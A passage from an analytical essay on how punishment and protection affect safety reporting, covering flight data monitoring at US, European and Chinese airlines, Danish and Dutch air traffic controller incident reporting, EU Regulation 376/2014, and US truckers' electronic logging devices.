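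The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum is more open to comparing pilots. It describes some airlines that show pilots how they performed against the rest of their group, and others whose instructors use a pilot's own results to plan simulator sessions. It shares the fear that crews may "fly the recorder", paying more attention to limits than to good judgement, and wants airlines to set thresholds with enough margin that small deviations don't count. It objects most strongly to any link between fuel monitoring and discipline, which it considers unacceptable because a captain who expects criticism for carrying extra fuel may take off with too little.

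Averages are useful to a pilot because someone who has gradually started landing long may notice only when they see that colleagues do not. IFALPA's ban removes that benefit to prevent rivalry, and neither side has yet published a trial that would settle whether this is worth the loss.

### What anyone has measured

Flight data monitoring has found hazards. In the FAA's trial, steep descents close to the ground were much more common at major US cities than anyone had realised, and they clustered at particular airports. One airline traced those at one runway to an air traffic control procedure that brought aircraft in too high, and the FAA changed the approach. Crews had for years been required to report flying too fast with the flaps extended, but pilots could miss a brief excess during a busy approach, and the recorders showed that it happened more often than people had thought.

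Some corrections also seem to have worked. The FAA reported that telling pilots about unstable approaches made them less frequent, and that one airline's pilots flew visual approaches measurably better after it changed their training. Its notice gave no figures for either improvement and described no comparison group. Both improvements are in how pilots fly, so any reduction in crashes is inferred, though reasonably.

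In the early estimate of accidents prevented, a contractor for the FAA assumed that monitoring would cut the cost of accidents by 1 per cent. The contractor used a loss rate of two aircraft per million departures at $150 million each, or $300 per departure, so a 1 per cent cut would save $3. For a fleet of 50 aircraft, that came to $165,000 a year. The same fleet would save an estimated $486,000 on fuel and $1 million on engine maintenance, against costs of $759,000.

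On these figures, an airline with a fleet of that size would have a net gain of about $727,000 even if FOQA prevented no accidents. An airline with 15 aircraft would gain an estimated $11,800 a year, but would lose money without the $49,500 of assumed safety savings. The estimates were preliminary, and GAO could not verify them. They suggest that large airlines had a financial reason to want FOQA regardless of its effect on safety. These airlines may therefore have had more reason to stay in the programme than their threat to leave implied.

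None of this evidence isolates the effect of promising not to punish. The FAA's trial began in July 1995, five months after its letter on enforcement, and full partners needed an agreement with their pilots before they could take part. All of those airlines therefore monitored their flights under some form of protection, and the trial had no comparison group of pilots who faced fines for the same exceedances. Chinese airlines, which used this kind of data to punish crews, come closer to providing such a group.

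## Airline flight data in China: from punishment to conditional protection

In 1997 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) ordered airlines to fit quick access recorders to every aircraft that could carry one, to speed up incident investigations. Until then, an investigator had to remove the crash-protected recorder and wait several days for a laboratory to read it. The CAAC let each airline decide how to use the data from ordinary flights. *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes how this left airlines free to discipline pilots for any exceedance that looked like a departure from standard procedures. In China, unlike in the United States and Europe, the recorders came before any agreed limits on punishment.

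In a typical Chinese flight data programme, middle managers chose the penalty for an exceedance. They could fine or suspend a pilot, or name the crew in a notice to the whole fleet. Different managers could penalise the same exceedance differently.

### How crews responded to punishment

Shanghai Airlines started its programme in 2000. Fan Hai-xiang, who ran the airline's flight training centre and later designed its reform, told Rosenkrans that managers called in pilots whose flights had exceeded a limit and punished them. Crews responded by saying as little as possible, to avoid making trouble for themselves or their colleagues. The recorders kept working, but as at Sydney, only the crew could explain the readings. The information safety staff did get was often two or three weeks old, or too limited to use.

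Punishment also affected which pilot flew the aircraft. When a first officer made a mistake, managers punished the captain too, so captains began to keep the controls for themselves. Fan thought this damaged teamwork in the cockpit, and it must also have given first officers less practice. He doesn't count the landings they missed, although the airline's notices recorded which pilot had been flying. The cause may also be narrower than punishment in general, since an airline could keep its fines and still remove this incentive by no longer penalising captains for other people's errors.

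Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China who presented the Shanghai results with Fan, said that pilots who knew the "QAR [quick access recorder] police" were watching flew by the book so strictly that it impaired their judgement. This was his impression as a trainer, and he offered no measurements.

### A promise with conditions

In 2003 the CAAC asked airlines to create non-punitive programmes. Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) reported that non-punitive monitoring would become an international standard for operators of some commercial aircraft on 1 January 2005.

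Fan had visited non-punitive programmes in several Western countries, but his senior managers refused to stop naming crews after the most serious exceedances. When the audience at a regional safety seminar in 2004 asked whether his plan was punitive or non-punitive, he answered that it would be "less punitive". He believed many pilots wanted no more than that. Pilots who had made big mistakes told him that punishment was right, while those punished for small ones called it unfair and went quiet. These conversations are weak evidence of what pilots privately thought, because a pilot in trouble has good reason to tell a manager that the punishment is deserved.

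The airline tried the new scheme in 2005 and adopted it fully in 2006. A crew is neither punished nor named for a minor or moderate exceedance if it reports the event within 48 hours, the safety office confirms the report against the recorder data, and the crew has had no related exceedance in the previous 12 months. The safety office analyses every flight. When it finds an exceedance, it tells a quality supervisor, who talks to the crew and decides whether to notify the fleet and whether to name anyone. Only the supervisor may reveal a crew's identity. The supervisor's job resembles the gatekeeper's, but the supervisor works in the airline's flight operations department and does not represent a union. Line pilots did help choose the parameters and limits, and objected to the airline's plan to name crews for one type of exceedance.

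Shanghai Airlines set out the consequences of a hard landing under a typical Chinese programme and under its own scheme:

| Load at touchdown | Typical Chinese programme | Shanghai Airlines' conditional scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 g or less (minor) | Counselling | Trend monitoring only, if the crew meets all three conditions |
| 1.6 g (moderate) | Fine, suspension or naming, at a middle manager's discretion | Counselling; middle managers do not learn the crew's names unless it failed to report within 48 hours |
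| 1.8 g (severe) | As for 1.6 g | Discipline; the notice to the fleet omits names unless the crew failed to report in time or the event recurs |
| 2.0 g (severe hard landing) | As for 1.6 g | Suspension, retraining and naming, and possibly a fine, even if the crew reported |

Above 2.0 g, or if the landing causes damage, the CAAC investigates and the programme no longer determines the consequences. The Sydney landing, at 2.96 g, would have fallen under this rule. Virgin Australia's threshold for a hard landing was 2.2 g, so Shanghai Airlines could suspend a pilot for a landing that Virgin Australia would not have classed as hard, although limits depend partly on aircraft type.

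Practice may not have matched the table exactly. Fan and Hankins both describe managers punishing minor exceedances under the old rules, for which the table lists only counselling. Rosenkrans writes that under the new rules every severe exceedance, which would include a landing at 1.8 g, leads automatically to naming. He gives the penalty as a fine, a 30-day suspension and simulator retraining, but not dismissal.

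A crew that has just landed firmly may not know how many g the aircraft recorded. If it was 1.6 g, reporting the landing keeps their names from the manager who might punish them. At 1.8 g they face discipline anyway, but reporting can keep their names out of the notice to the fleet. At 2.0 g reporting makes no difference, and if the landing was normal, the airline takes no action. Because the recorder will reveal the landing in any case, the crew can gain by reporting and has almost nothing to lose. Shanghai Airlines still threatened punishment, but part of the threat now applied to failing to report rather than to the exceedance.

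Pilots have the least incentive to explain the events that the airline most needs to understand. A crew certain to be suspended for a 2.0 g landing gains nothing by being candid about it. A pilot who has a second exceedance of the same kind within a year also loses protection for it, even if they report it promptly. Managers may reasonably want to do more about a repeated error, but this leaves pilots with a persistent difficulty the least reason to discuss it.

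Some middle managers resisted the change. When the airline issued its first notice without names, the manager of two Boeing 737 fleets asked Fan who had made the mistake, saying that if the crew belonged to another manager's fleet, he would do nothing in his own. Fan refused to tell him because he wanted the manager to look for the same problem among his own crews. Naming crews had therefore also impeded learning by letting managers dismiss an event as somebody else's problem.

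### From four reports to 716

Crews filed four reports in 2004. They filed 262 in 2005, when the trial began, then 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. The 1,518 reports from 2005 to 2007 led to 77 notices to the fleet, and the airline named the crew in nine of them. Fan says that the rate of exceedances did not rise.

The last finding, from the recorders, matters most. It means that the increase in reports was not simply due to worse flying. It also counts against the argument that punishment is needed as a deterrent, since the airline had stopped punishing most smaller exceedances and pilots did not commit more of them. But the penalties for severe exceedances remained, and Fan gives no figures for the exceedance rate. He also does not claim that the rate fell, as one would hope if the extra reports had led to better training.

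Many of the reports concerned events that were not exceedances. Most came from pilots who suspected a hard or long landing, or who misunderstood what counted as an event. The incentives would encourage such reports, because a crew in doubt is safer filing one. About 29 per cent of the reports concerned hard landings, 25 per cent bank angle and 24 per cent sink rate. A report of a normal landing that felt hard shows that the crew is willing to speak, but it seldom reveals a hazard. The safety office was already matching reports with flight data, but Fan does not give the share of recorded exceedances that crews also reported.

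The airline also gave crews new ways to report, eventually accepting reports through a secure website, on paper and by telephone. The website let pilots read anonymous accounts of other crews' events. All four reports in 2004 came through one channel. In 2005, two channels received about 130 reports each, so the second probably explains no more than half of the increase from 2004. A third channel came into use in 2007. The other two received at most 563 reports combined that year, compared with 540 in 2006, so nearly all the growth in the final year coincided with the new channel.

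These are one airline's own figures, presented by the manager who designed the scheme, with no comparison airline. Even so, a rise from four reports to 262 in a year is too large to dismiss. It is unclear from the figures whether crews reported because the airline had become more forgiving or because not reporting had become riskier. Separating the two would require an airline that made only one of these changes. Fan also says that captains became comfortable letting first officers fly again, which would matter more than the number of reports, but he gives no count for that.

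### The regulator starts watching every flight

Shanghai's scheme did not spread quickly. Fang Jun, who coordinated international safety programmes at the CAAC, acknowledged to Rosenkrans that some airlines were still using flight data mainly to punish pilots. He promised a new document that would restrict use of the data to improving safety. At that time airlines sent monthly trend data, without names, to the CAAC's regional offices, and headquarters did not collect it.

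The CAAC has since built a national flight data station. Yu (2019), in *Big Data Ensures the Safety Development of China Civil Aviation*, dates the decision to August 2012 and the system's completion to January 2018. By late 2019 the station covered more than 3,700 aircraft and over 98 per cent of flights, or more than 16,000 a day. About 90 per cent of the data arrived wirelessly. In the United States, by contrast, data from individual flights stays with the airline.

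Yu's presentation labels the station a "CAAC Supervision Tool" and lists promoting an honest safety culture among its tasks. The software detects 31 kinds of "red event", the most serious category. It found 647 in 2018, or roughly one in 9,000 flights if traffic was similar to the 2019 figure. Staff compare red events with airlines' safety reports and track the proportion that airlines report. Regional officials and the airlines investigate the events. The CAAC now uses recorded flight data to check whether airlines report events, as Shanghai Airlines did with its crews.

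Analysts at the station have also used flight data to learn about hazards, without needing to name or punish a pilot. After terrain warnings at Cangyuan airport, they looked for the causes and pressed the equipment makers to correct their terrain database. At Dali, they studied 2,697 landings to see how approach speed affected the runway left for stopping. They also found that crews of one aircraft type at one airline were lifting off with the nose too low and the speed too high, which made an overrun more likely.

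Meanwhile, the CAAC was campaigning to improve discipline among aviation staff. China described the campaign in ICAO's *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021), a paper it presented to a regional safety meeting. In 2021 officials in the central and southern region began piloting a scheme to score flight crews' conduct, which included a list of misconduct and an element called "operational quality tracking". The paper does not explain whether that tracking uses recorder data, though the Chinese term for flight data monitoring translates as "flight quality monitoring". China presented the campaign as a way to build a "positive and just safety culture", yet its list of six problems to correct in 2021 included "No-punishment". Reason would accept that gross violations need a response, but scoring everyone's daily conduct goes well beyond his idea of a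 just culture.

The paper credits the campaign with a 55 per cent fall in human-factor events in the north-east in the last quarter of 2020, compared with a year earlier, and there were none in December. Deterrence may explain the fall, but the comparison covers only one quarter of a pandemic year and doesn't give the number of flights. Staff may also report fewer of their errors when their conduct is being scored. Data from the national station could help settle this by showing whether recorded red events fell as well.

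### What the current rules forbid

In April 2024 China's Ministry of Transport issued new rules for airlines that fly large aircraft, and existing airlines had until 1 January 2026 to comply fully. The revision brought changes to the annexes of the international aviation convention into Chinese law, according to Lexis China. Each airline must now run a flight data programme that is "non-punitive" and protects both the data and its sources. The ministry's *Definitions*, an annex to the rules, describes such a programme as a tool for finding hazards and improving training, procedures and maintenance.

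A separate article limits what airlines may do with quick access recorder data outside an accident or incident investigation, and it does not list disciplining pilots as a permitted use. Airlines may use the data in the flight data programme, for maintenance, in legal proceedings unrelated to an event under investigation, or after removing identities. They may also release it under a data protection procedure. All these uses must meet international standards for protecting safety information.

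A strict reading of these articles would rule out Shanghai's 30-day suspension for a 2.0 g landing as well as the older fines. But the article that requires a non-punitive programme does not define "non-punitive", so an airline might argue that a conditional scheme still qualifies. An airline that breaks either article faces a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, or up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases, which is a small sum for a large company.

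The same rules give the regulator much more freedom. Airlines must send it statistics and trend reports, and it may examine raw recorder data whenever it thinks this necessary. Unlike the American rule, which restricts how the regulator uses the data, the Chinese rules restrict the airline. Chinese officials can also fine individual staff 500 to 1,000 yuan for breaking the rules or failing to follow the airline's manual, and the article on flight data does not forbid them to use recorder data as evidence. China's trial *Measures for the Management of Civil Aviation Data* (2025) limits how the government may use the company data it needs, but allows it to use them to supervise the industry.

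Airlines must also report human errors by flight crews and maintenance staff within 72 hours, or risk fines in the same range as those for misusing flight data. This gives airlines a reason to encourage pilots to report their own errors. A pilot deciding whether to do so has to consider what the regulator might do with the report, as well as what the airline has promised.

Researchers are meanwhile developing ways to judge individual pilots from the data. In *Refined evaluation model for pilot's individual exceedance risk based on QAR data*, Wang, An and colleagues, including Yu (2024), propose a way to rate each pilot's risk of exceeding limits. An airline could use this rating to offer a pilot extra training before a serious event. A regulator that scores pilots' discipline could also add the rating to the score, and it is unclear whether the 2024 restrictions on airlines would prevent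 this.

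## Air traffic controllers in Denmark and the Netherlands: incident reports under immunity and prosecution

Investigators have radar and radio recordings of air traffic, but they often depend on a controller's own report to learn that two aircraft came too close, and why. Around 2001, Denmark and the Netherlands changed the consequences of reporting in opposite directions. Denmark gave immunity from prosecution to people who reported incidents, while Dutch prosecutors took three controllers to court. These changes are close to natural experiments, in which outside events change one condition and leave the rest roughly the same, although in Denmark several conditions changed at once.

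### Denmark: publicity first, then immunity

Denmark's first change came in 1997, when the aviation regulator had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information act. Christensen (2007), one of the regulator's directors, recalls in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that operators reproached the agency and accident investigators stopped sending it supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. The reports were also not protected from use in prosecutions, but Christensen mentions no prosecutions in those years, so disclosure alone may have been enough to discourage reporting.

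In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members were not reporting. The main worry was unreported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum. Controllers feared sanctions if they reported these, particularly when they were partly at fault. A parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case, and in 2001 Parliament changed the law unanimously.

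The new law requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report a listed set of events, and anyone who fails to do so risks a fine. A person who reports within 72 hours has immunity from prosecution and from discipline by an employer. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, or alcohol or drug abuse. The reports are confidential and can no longer be obtained through freedom of information requests, and an official who reveals their contents commits an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) draws on an account by Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. The article describes the law as the only one in Denmark that guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable offence.

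The duty to report makes the immunity more effective. Suppose a controller clears two aircraft to the same altitude and one of the pilots notices. The pilot has to report it, so the controller cannot count on the error staying hidden. If the controller also reports it, the pilot's account will not incriminate the controller. A controller who says nothing loses the immunity and risks a fine. Shanghai Airlines later gave its pilots a similar choice, except that the flight recorder, rather than another person, could reveal the error.

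At Naviair, the shift supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only the incident investigators can open. The investigators, most of whom still work as controllers, interview everyone involved in a loss of separation and recommend changes within ten weeks. They may give a reporter's name to management only for gross negligence, substance abuse or evidence of declining competence.

Naviair may retrain the controller, limit the positions they work or withdraw their certification, provided that the purpose is not to punish. Losing certification can still have serious consequences for someone who made an honest mistake. American airlines and pilots rejected a similar distinction between punitive and remedial action in 2000. Danish controllers worked under it, perhaps because colleagues rather than a government enforcement agency made the first judgement.

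### From 15 reports to 980

According to GAIN Working Group E, Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after, about 65 times as many. The two totals cover different kinds of events, according to *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament by the Leiden psychologist Patrick Hudson. Before the law, controllers reported only losses of separation, while the 980 reports covered everything on the new list, including equipment failures and aircraft that strayed from their clearances. Reports of losses of separation alone roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

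A threefold increase is still large, and some of it must have come from controllers reporting a larger share of incidents. Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours, more than in the whole of the previous year, and the number of incidents cannot have risen that much in a day.

Pilots already had a reporting scheme, so their figures are easier to compare. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a UN aviation conference, puts the increase in their reports at more than 75 per cent but does not give the starting year. If that year was the low point after the 1997 disclosure, pilot reporting may have done little more than return to its 1996 level.

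Across Danish aviation, people filed 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24 per cent of them on air traffic control. By 27 March 2007, the total since the law took effect had reached 20,722, or about 3,700 a year. The annual count jumped once and then stayed at the new level for more than five years. It would probably have fallen again if people had found that the promise of immunity was false.

### A near-collision in fog at Schiphol

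On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 began its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport while a truck was about to tow a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 crossing in front of them and stopped in time.

SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) describes how controllers lost track of an aircraft under tow. Fog hid the runway from the tower. An assistant controller, who had no ground radar screen, misunderstood the tow's position after unclear radio messages and passed the mistake to a trainee controller. The trainee saw the tow on radar at the runway's edge and concluded that it had finished crossing, when it had not yet started. The buttons for the lights that hold traffic at the crossing were new and ambiguously labelled. The trainee's coach was also supervising the tower. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control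 organisation, made 23 recommendations and the national safety board made nine, all about organisational failings.

The prosecutor charged the assistant, the trainee and the coach with providing air traffic control in a way that was or could be dangerous. In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. Both sides appealed. In 2002 three judges visited the tower and acknowledged that its facilities had been "less than optimal". They treated the case as an infringement, for which Dutch law presumes blame, and found all three controllers guilty. They imposed no punishment, which ruled out any further appeal.

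The prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, later defended the case at a symposium described in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium*. She called the incident a potential Tenerife, after the 1977 runway collision that killed 583 people, and said she had to act because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out. She regarded the prosecution as a solid start for just culture in the Netherlands. Ideally, in her view, controllers, their employer and the inspectorate would handle incidents so well that prosecutors had nothing left to do.

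LVNL was furious, because it considered the controllers' actions honest mistakes. It argued that prosecutors should have charged the organisation, which had trained the staff, written the procedure and installed the buttons. That is partly an argument about whom to hold responsible, and someone who believes in deterrence could accept it, since a fine for LVNL might have led to better buttons and convicting a trainee could not.

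### Where the 50 per cent comes from

Accounts of the case often say that controllers' incident reports fell by half. SKYbrary gives the figure without a source. In a news article soon after the final judgment, Moxon attributes it to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and quotes LVNL's head, Eric Kroese, as saying that LVNL was still suffering from the case. An editorial in Flight International attributes the figure to LVNL. LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, said much the same at the prosecutors' symposium, and gave the controllers' reasoning as "I'm not going to write myself a ticket." The figure therefore seems to come from LVNL, which had access to the numbers but was also a party to the dispute.

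These accounts disagree about which reports fell. SKYbrary refers to all controllers' reports over the years of the proceedings, while Brüggen spoke of the serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself. The most useful evidence is a graph of yearly counts from 1999 to 2008 in a Lund University master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009). It shows a dip in 2001 for both more and less severe incidents. The timing fits a reaction to the first convictions, in August of that year, or to the charges before them, but the dip cannot be a reaction to the final judgment, which came in 2002. A dip in one year is also a smaller claim than a halving over several years.

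Eurocontrol's Erik Merckx said that reporting had not fallen in the same way across Europe, which suggests a cause specific to the Netherlands, although Eurocontrol's system for collecting reports was still new. Dutch controllers probably reported less for a time, but the figure of 50 per cent is an interested party's summary and is not strong evidence of the size of the drop.

Houtman had worked for the Dutch aviation police for about 20 years before moving to LVNL, and wrote the thesis under Dekker's supervision. It is based on 57 interviews, 35 questionnaires and 165 accident reports. Houtman found many of the interviewees through personal contacts, and some of the people whose cases were most relevant declined to take part. Houtman concludes that more forceful use of criminal law makes people in some fields less willing to report.

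Some of its findings suggest a weaker effect. Interviewees seldom gave fear of a criminal investigation as their first reason for not reporting, and they also mentioned shame and cumbersome procedures. Two Dutch airlines had faced criminal investigations after accidents, and one of these investigations led to a prosecution. Both airlines told Houtman they had seen no resulting fall in reports. Houtman suggests that alarm may spread faster among controllers than among pilots because controllers meet more colleagues during a shift, but did not test this.

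Other findings support this conclusion. Pilots and controllers tended to report incidents that the recorders would reveal anyway, so their reports added little about the incidents the recorders would miss, where investigators needed them most. The thesis also describes a place on an airfield where a crew entered a runway by mistake. A disciplinary board punished the captain in 1969, but crews were making a similar error there decades later. These errors became less frequent after safety investigations led to improvements. Punishing the captain had clearly left the hazard in place, although one location is not much evidence about deterrence in general.

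### How Dutch prosecutors handle reports now

Hudson saw a problem in the wording of Article 5.3 of the Dutch Aviation Act, which forbids taking part in air traffic in a way that endangers people or property. People usually report an event because it created some danger, so almost any honest report describes a possible offence. He urged the Netherlands to copy the Danish immunity and to have aviation and legal experts agree in advance on a short list of unacceptable behaviour.

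The prosecutors have since adopted a policy of restraint. A bureau in the transport inspectorate receives confidential reports and has agreed to forward only those that raise a suspicion of intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors discuss borderline cases with industry representatives. After a serious event, LVNL contacts the prosecutors and reports the event on its website, and the prosecutors wait for the result of LVNL's internal investigation. According to the Public Prosecution Service, openness counts in a person's favour, while a failure to take responsibility may be a reason to prosecute.

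One of its cases illustrates the second half of that policy. An instructor at Hilversum had to swerve to avoid another aircraft, whose pilot told the airport manager to call the aviation police if he had a problem. The pilot later claimed to have hit a bird. The prosecutor checked the story with his witnesses, who did not support it. The judge fined the pilot €2,000, half of it conditional.

The agreement with the bureau covers only one of the ways a case can reach the prosecutor. In one case, a private pilot flew too close to a glider that was taking off, and the glider's occupants reported him to the aviation police. The pilot had taken the right evasive action, but the prosecutor thought he should have paid closer attention near a gliding field, and the pilot accepted a settlement of €1,000. That sounds more like ordinary carelessness than gross negligence. The prosecution service acknowledges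 that it is stricter with private flying than with airlines and LVNL, which investigate their own incidents. Its restraint is also a policy, like the FAA's 1995 letter, so a later prosecutor could abandon it more easily than Denmark could repeal a law.

### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports is roughly the number of events, times the share that people notice, times the share of noticed events that they report. Fear of punishment mainly affects the last factor, but a change in any of the three changes the total, as does a longer list of reportable events. One event can also produce two reports, which Danish law encourages because the pilot and the controller each need the immunity.

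Despite this, the Danish figures allow a rough estimate of the share of losses of separation that went unreported before the law. Suppose that 45 occurred each year, both before and after the law, and that controllers reported all of them afterwards. The earlier 15 reports then covered a third of the true number. If controllers still missed some after the law, the true number was higher and the earlier share was below a third. So if traffic and safety stayed the same, controllers had been leaving at least two-thirds of these events unreported. This estimate would be too high if the new rules drew in milder cases or if two controllers often reported the same event.

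Publicity can also raise or lower the number of incidents reported. In autumn 2002 the Danish regulator ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Reported incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in the three years to 2006. Christensen presents this as gradual improvement. Private pilots are unlikely to have doubled their errors just after the campaign, so the rise probably reflects better reporting. The fall might then reflect worse reporting as pilots forgot the campaign. But reports of all kinds held fairly steady over those years, which makes a real improvement somewhat more likely.

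The duty to report is the hardest influence to separate from immunity in the Danish results, because the 2001 law introduced both immunity for controllers who reported incidents and fines for those who did not. Naviair also set up a department of six investigators and specialists, let controllers report electronically, and began regular briefings on what the reports had revealed. Any of these changes could have increased reporting. The halving of reports after 1997 is clearer evidence, because releasing the reports did not change anyone's duty to file them. It supports the value of confidentiality, but provides little evidence about the effect of punishment.

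Nørbjerg's published figures include no independent count of losses of separation, such as one from radar data, to set against the reports.

### The European Union's version

In 2003 an EU directive required member states to refrain from proceedings over inadvertent breaches of the law that they knew about only through compulsory reports, except in cases of gross negligence. Regulation 376/2014 replaced it and has applied since 15 November 2015. Woodlock (2022), in *Procedural justice for all?*, quotes the regulation's definition of just culture. The definition has the familiar exceptions, and it counts an error as honest if the person's conduct was "commensurate with their experience and training".

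The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) turns this definition into specific protections. Authorities may use reports only for safety, not to assign blame. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. States may not use the report against staff in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, or take action over inadvertent breaches that they know about only from a report. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, or when a person manifestly and seriously disregards an obvious risk and fails profoundly in their professional duty. National criminal law continues to apply.

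These terms might not have helped the controllers at Schiphol. The Delta crew saw the 747, so the authorities could learn of the event without a controller's report. The Danish immunity, as Nørbjerg describes it, would probably have protected all three controllers if they had reported within 72 hours, because a pilot's report does not cancel it and no accident had occurred.

The regulation has coincided with more reporting. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) records just over 200,000 reports in the EU's central database for 2015 and 291,458 for 2019, an increase of about 45 per cent. This count has the same problems as the Danish counts, on a larger scale. The regulation required companies to set up reporting systems, which some had lacked, and most national databases do not separate compulsory reports from voluntary ones,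 so the Commission cannot tell how much more willing people have become to report.

In a fuller evaluation, the European Commission (2021) credited the regulation with helping to make aviation safer, but found gaps in the protection of reporters. Some states had not appointed a body to ensure that protection, and most still needed formal arrangements between their aviation and judicial authorities, like those the Dutch developed after the Schiphol case.

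The same rules can also feel different from one country to another. Woodlock surveyed licensed aircraft maintenance engineers in Sweden, Norway and Portugal, all of whom work under the regulation. Swedish engineers were the most likely to consider the reporting process fair, while anxiety about legal consequences had the most influence in Portugal. Reports to the authorities have risen in all three countries since 2015, but this increase does not mean that engineers no longer fear legal consequences.

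## Truck drivers' electronic logs in the United States: an automatic record built for enforcement

Air traffic controllers can decide whether to report an error, but American truck drivers can't choose whether most of their driving time is recorded, because an electronic logging device connected to the engine records when the truck moves. The record was meant for punitive use from the start, since Congress required the devices so that officers could catch drivers who work too long. Trucking also offers better evidence about enforcement than aviation does, because the requirement began on a known date, officers enforced it lightly and then strictly, and large carriers that already had the devices provide a comparison.

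### From the logbook to the engine

Federal rules have limited the working hours of interstate truckers since 1937. Truckers, employers and customers have evaded them for just as long when money was at stake, according to Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review*, which discusses sociologist Karen Levy's book on electronic logs. Today the driver of a goods truck may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and may not drive once 14 hours have passed since starting work. Time spent waiting at a warehouse counts toward the 14 hours. Carriers pay most long-distance drivers by output, so they earn less when they lose driving time.

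A paper log was a grid covering 24 hours, on which the driver drew a line to show time spent driving, doing other work, resting in the cab's sleeper berth or off duty. A driver who had spent 13 hours at the wheel could record 11 and mark the other two as sleep. Some drivers left the page blank until they expected an inspection, and some kept a second logbook. To prove the log false, an officer needed something like a fuel receipt or toll record that placed the truck somewhere else.

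An electronic logging device reads from the engine whether it is running, whether the truck is moving, how many miles the truck has traveled, and how many hours the engine has run. It adds the date, time and location, and switches the driver's status to "driving" once the truck reaches about 5 miles an hour. The rules do not require it to record speed or braking.

Drivers still have to log in and, when the truck is stopped, record whether they are resting or doing other work. They can correct an entry if they add a note explaining why, and the device keeps the original. A carrier can propose a correction, but the driver has to approve it. Neither the driver nor the carrier may shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically, although they can reassign it if the device credited it to the wrong person.

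The record is therefore much more reliable about when the truck moved than about what the driver did while it was stopped. A driver can still log two hours of unloading as rest. Drivers can also mark a trip as "personal conveyance", meaning private use of the truck while off duty, and some use this to move a load closer to its destination. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* (2026) calls this an "old-school" false log. Trucks with engines built before 2000 do not need a logging device.

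### Limits on the government, and fewer on the employer

American aviation rules let the regulator learn from airlines' flight data but mostly forbid it to use the data to punish anyone, and trucking law is close to the reverse. Under the 2012 Act that required electronic logs, the Department of Transportation may use the logs' data only to enforce its motor carrier safety rules, and must ensure that officers use the data only to check compliance with the limits on drivers' hours. An officer should therefore not write a speeding ticket from a log. Read literally, the Act also leaves the department little room to analyse ordinary trips for the causes of fatigue or delay, as an airline does with flight data.

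Congress set a second limit in 1988 when it said that any rule requiring such devices must ensure that nobody uses them to harass drivers, although employers could use them to monitor productivity. Drivers feared that a dispatcher who could see unused legal hours would press a tired driver to keep going. In 2010 the department's trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), ordered carriers with serious hours violations to install recorders. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, sued. In August 2011 a federal appeals court in Chicago struck down the rule because the FMCSA had not dealt with harassment as the law required.

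The FMCSA addressed harassment in a new rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). Under the rule, a carrier harasses a driver if it uses information from the device in a way that it knows, or should know, will make the driver break the hours limits or drive while ill or exhausted. Drivers can complain to the FMCSA and can mute the device while in the sleeper berth. The association challenged this rule too, arguing partly that it imposed an unreasonable search, but the same court upheld it in 2016.

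The definition is narrow, so a carrier may still press a rested driver to drive every legal minute and may discipline drivers over what the logs contain. Many carriers also buy devices that collect far more than the rule requires. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes the government's mandate as the basis for surveillance by companies, which add their own monitoring to equipment they have to buy anyway. Levy told Truckers News, in *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, that drivers found the implied distrust hard to accept. Many of them thought the real problems were low pay and long waits at loading docks.

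### What happened when the devices became compulsory

The electronic logging requirement took effect on 18 December 2017, and officers began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018, with heavier penalties for driving without a device. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used this sequence to test the devices' effects in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. They had circulated an earlier version in 2019 as *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, and most press reports of their figures come from that version.

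The three researchers analysed four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable truck crash between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. They compared the change at small carriers, where the devices were mostly new, with the change at eight large carriers (seven in one account) that had installed them years earlier. Bad weather or a busy economy would not distort this comparison if it affected both groups equally.

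Supply Chain Dive reports the fall in violations of the hours rules across all carriers. The researchers' own summary, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MHL News, gives the rate of intentional violations, such as keeping a false log or driving past the daily limit, among owners of a single truck. The weekly accident counts come from *Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report* in The Truckers Report.

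| Period | Inspections that found an hours violation | Inspections of single-truck owners that found an intentional violation | Truck accidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the requirement | 6% | 10.6% | 1,717 |
| Light enforcement | 3.8% | 8.0% | 1,912 |
| Strict enforcement | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1,703 |

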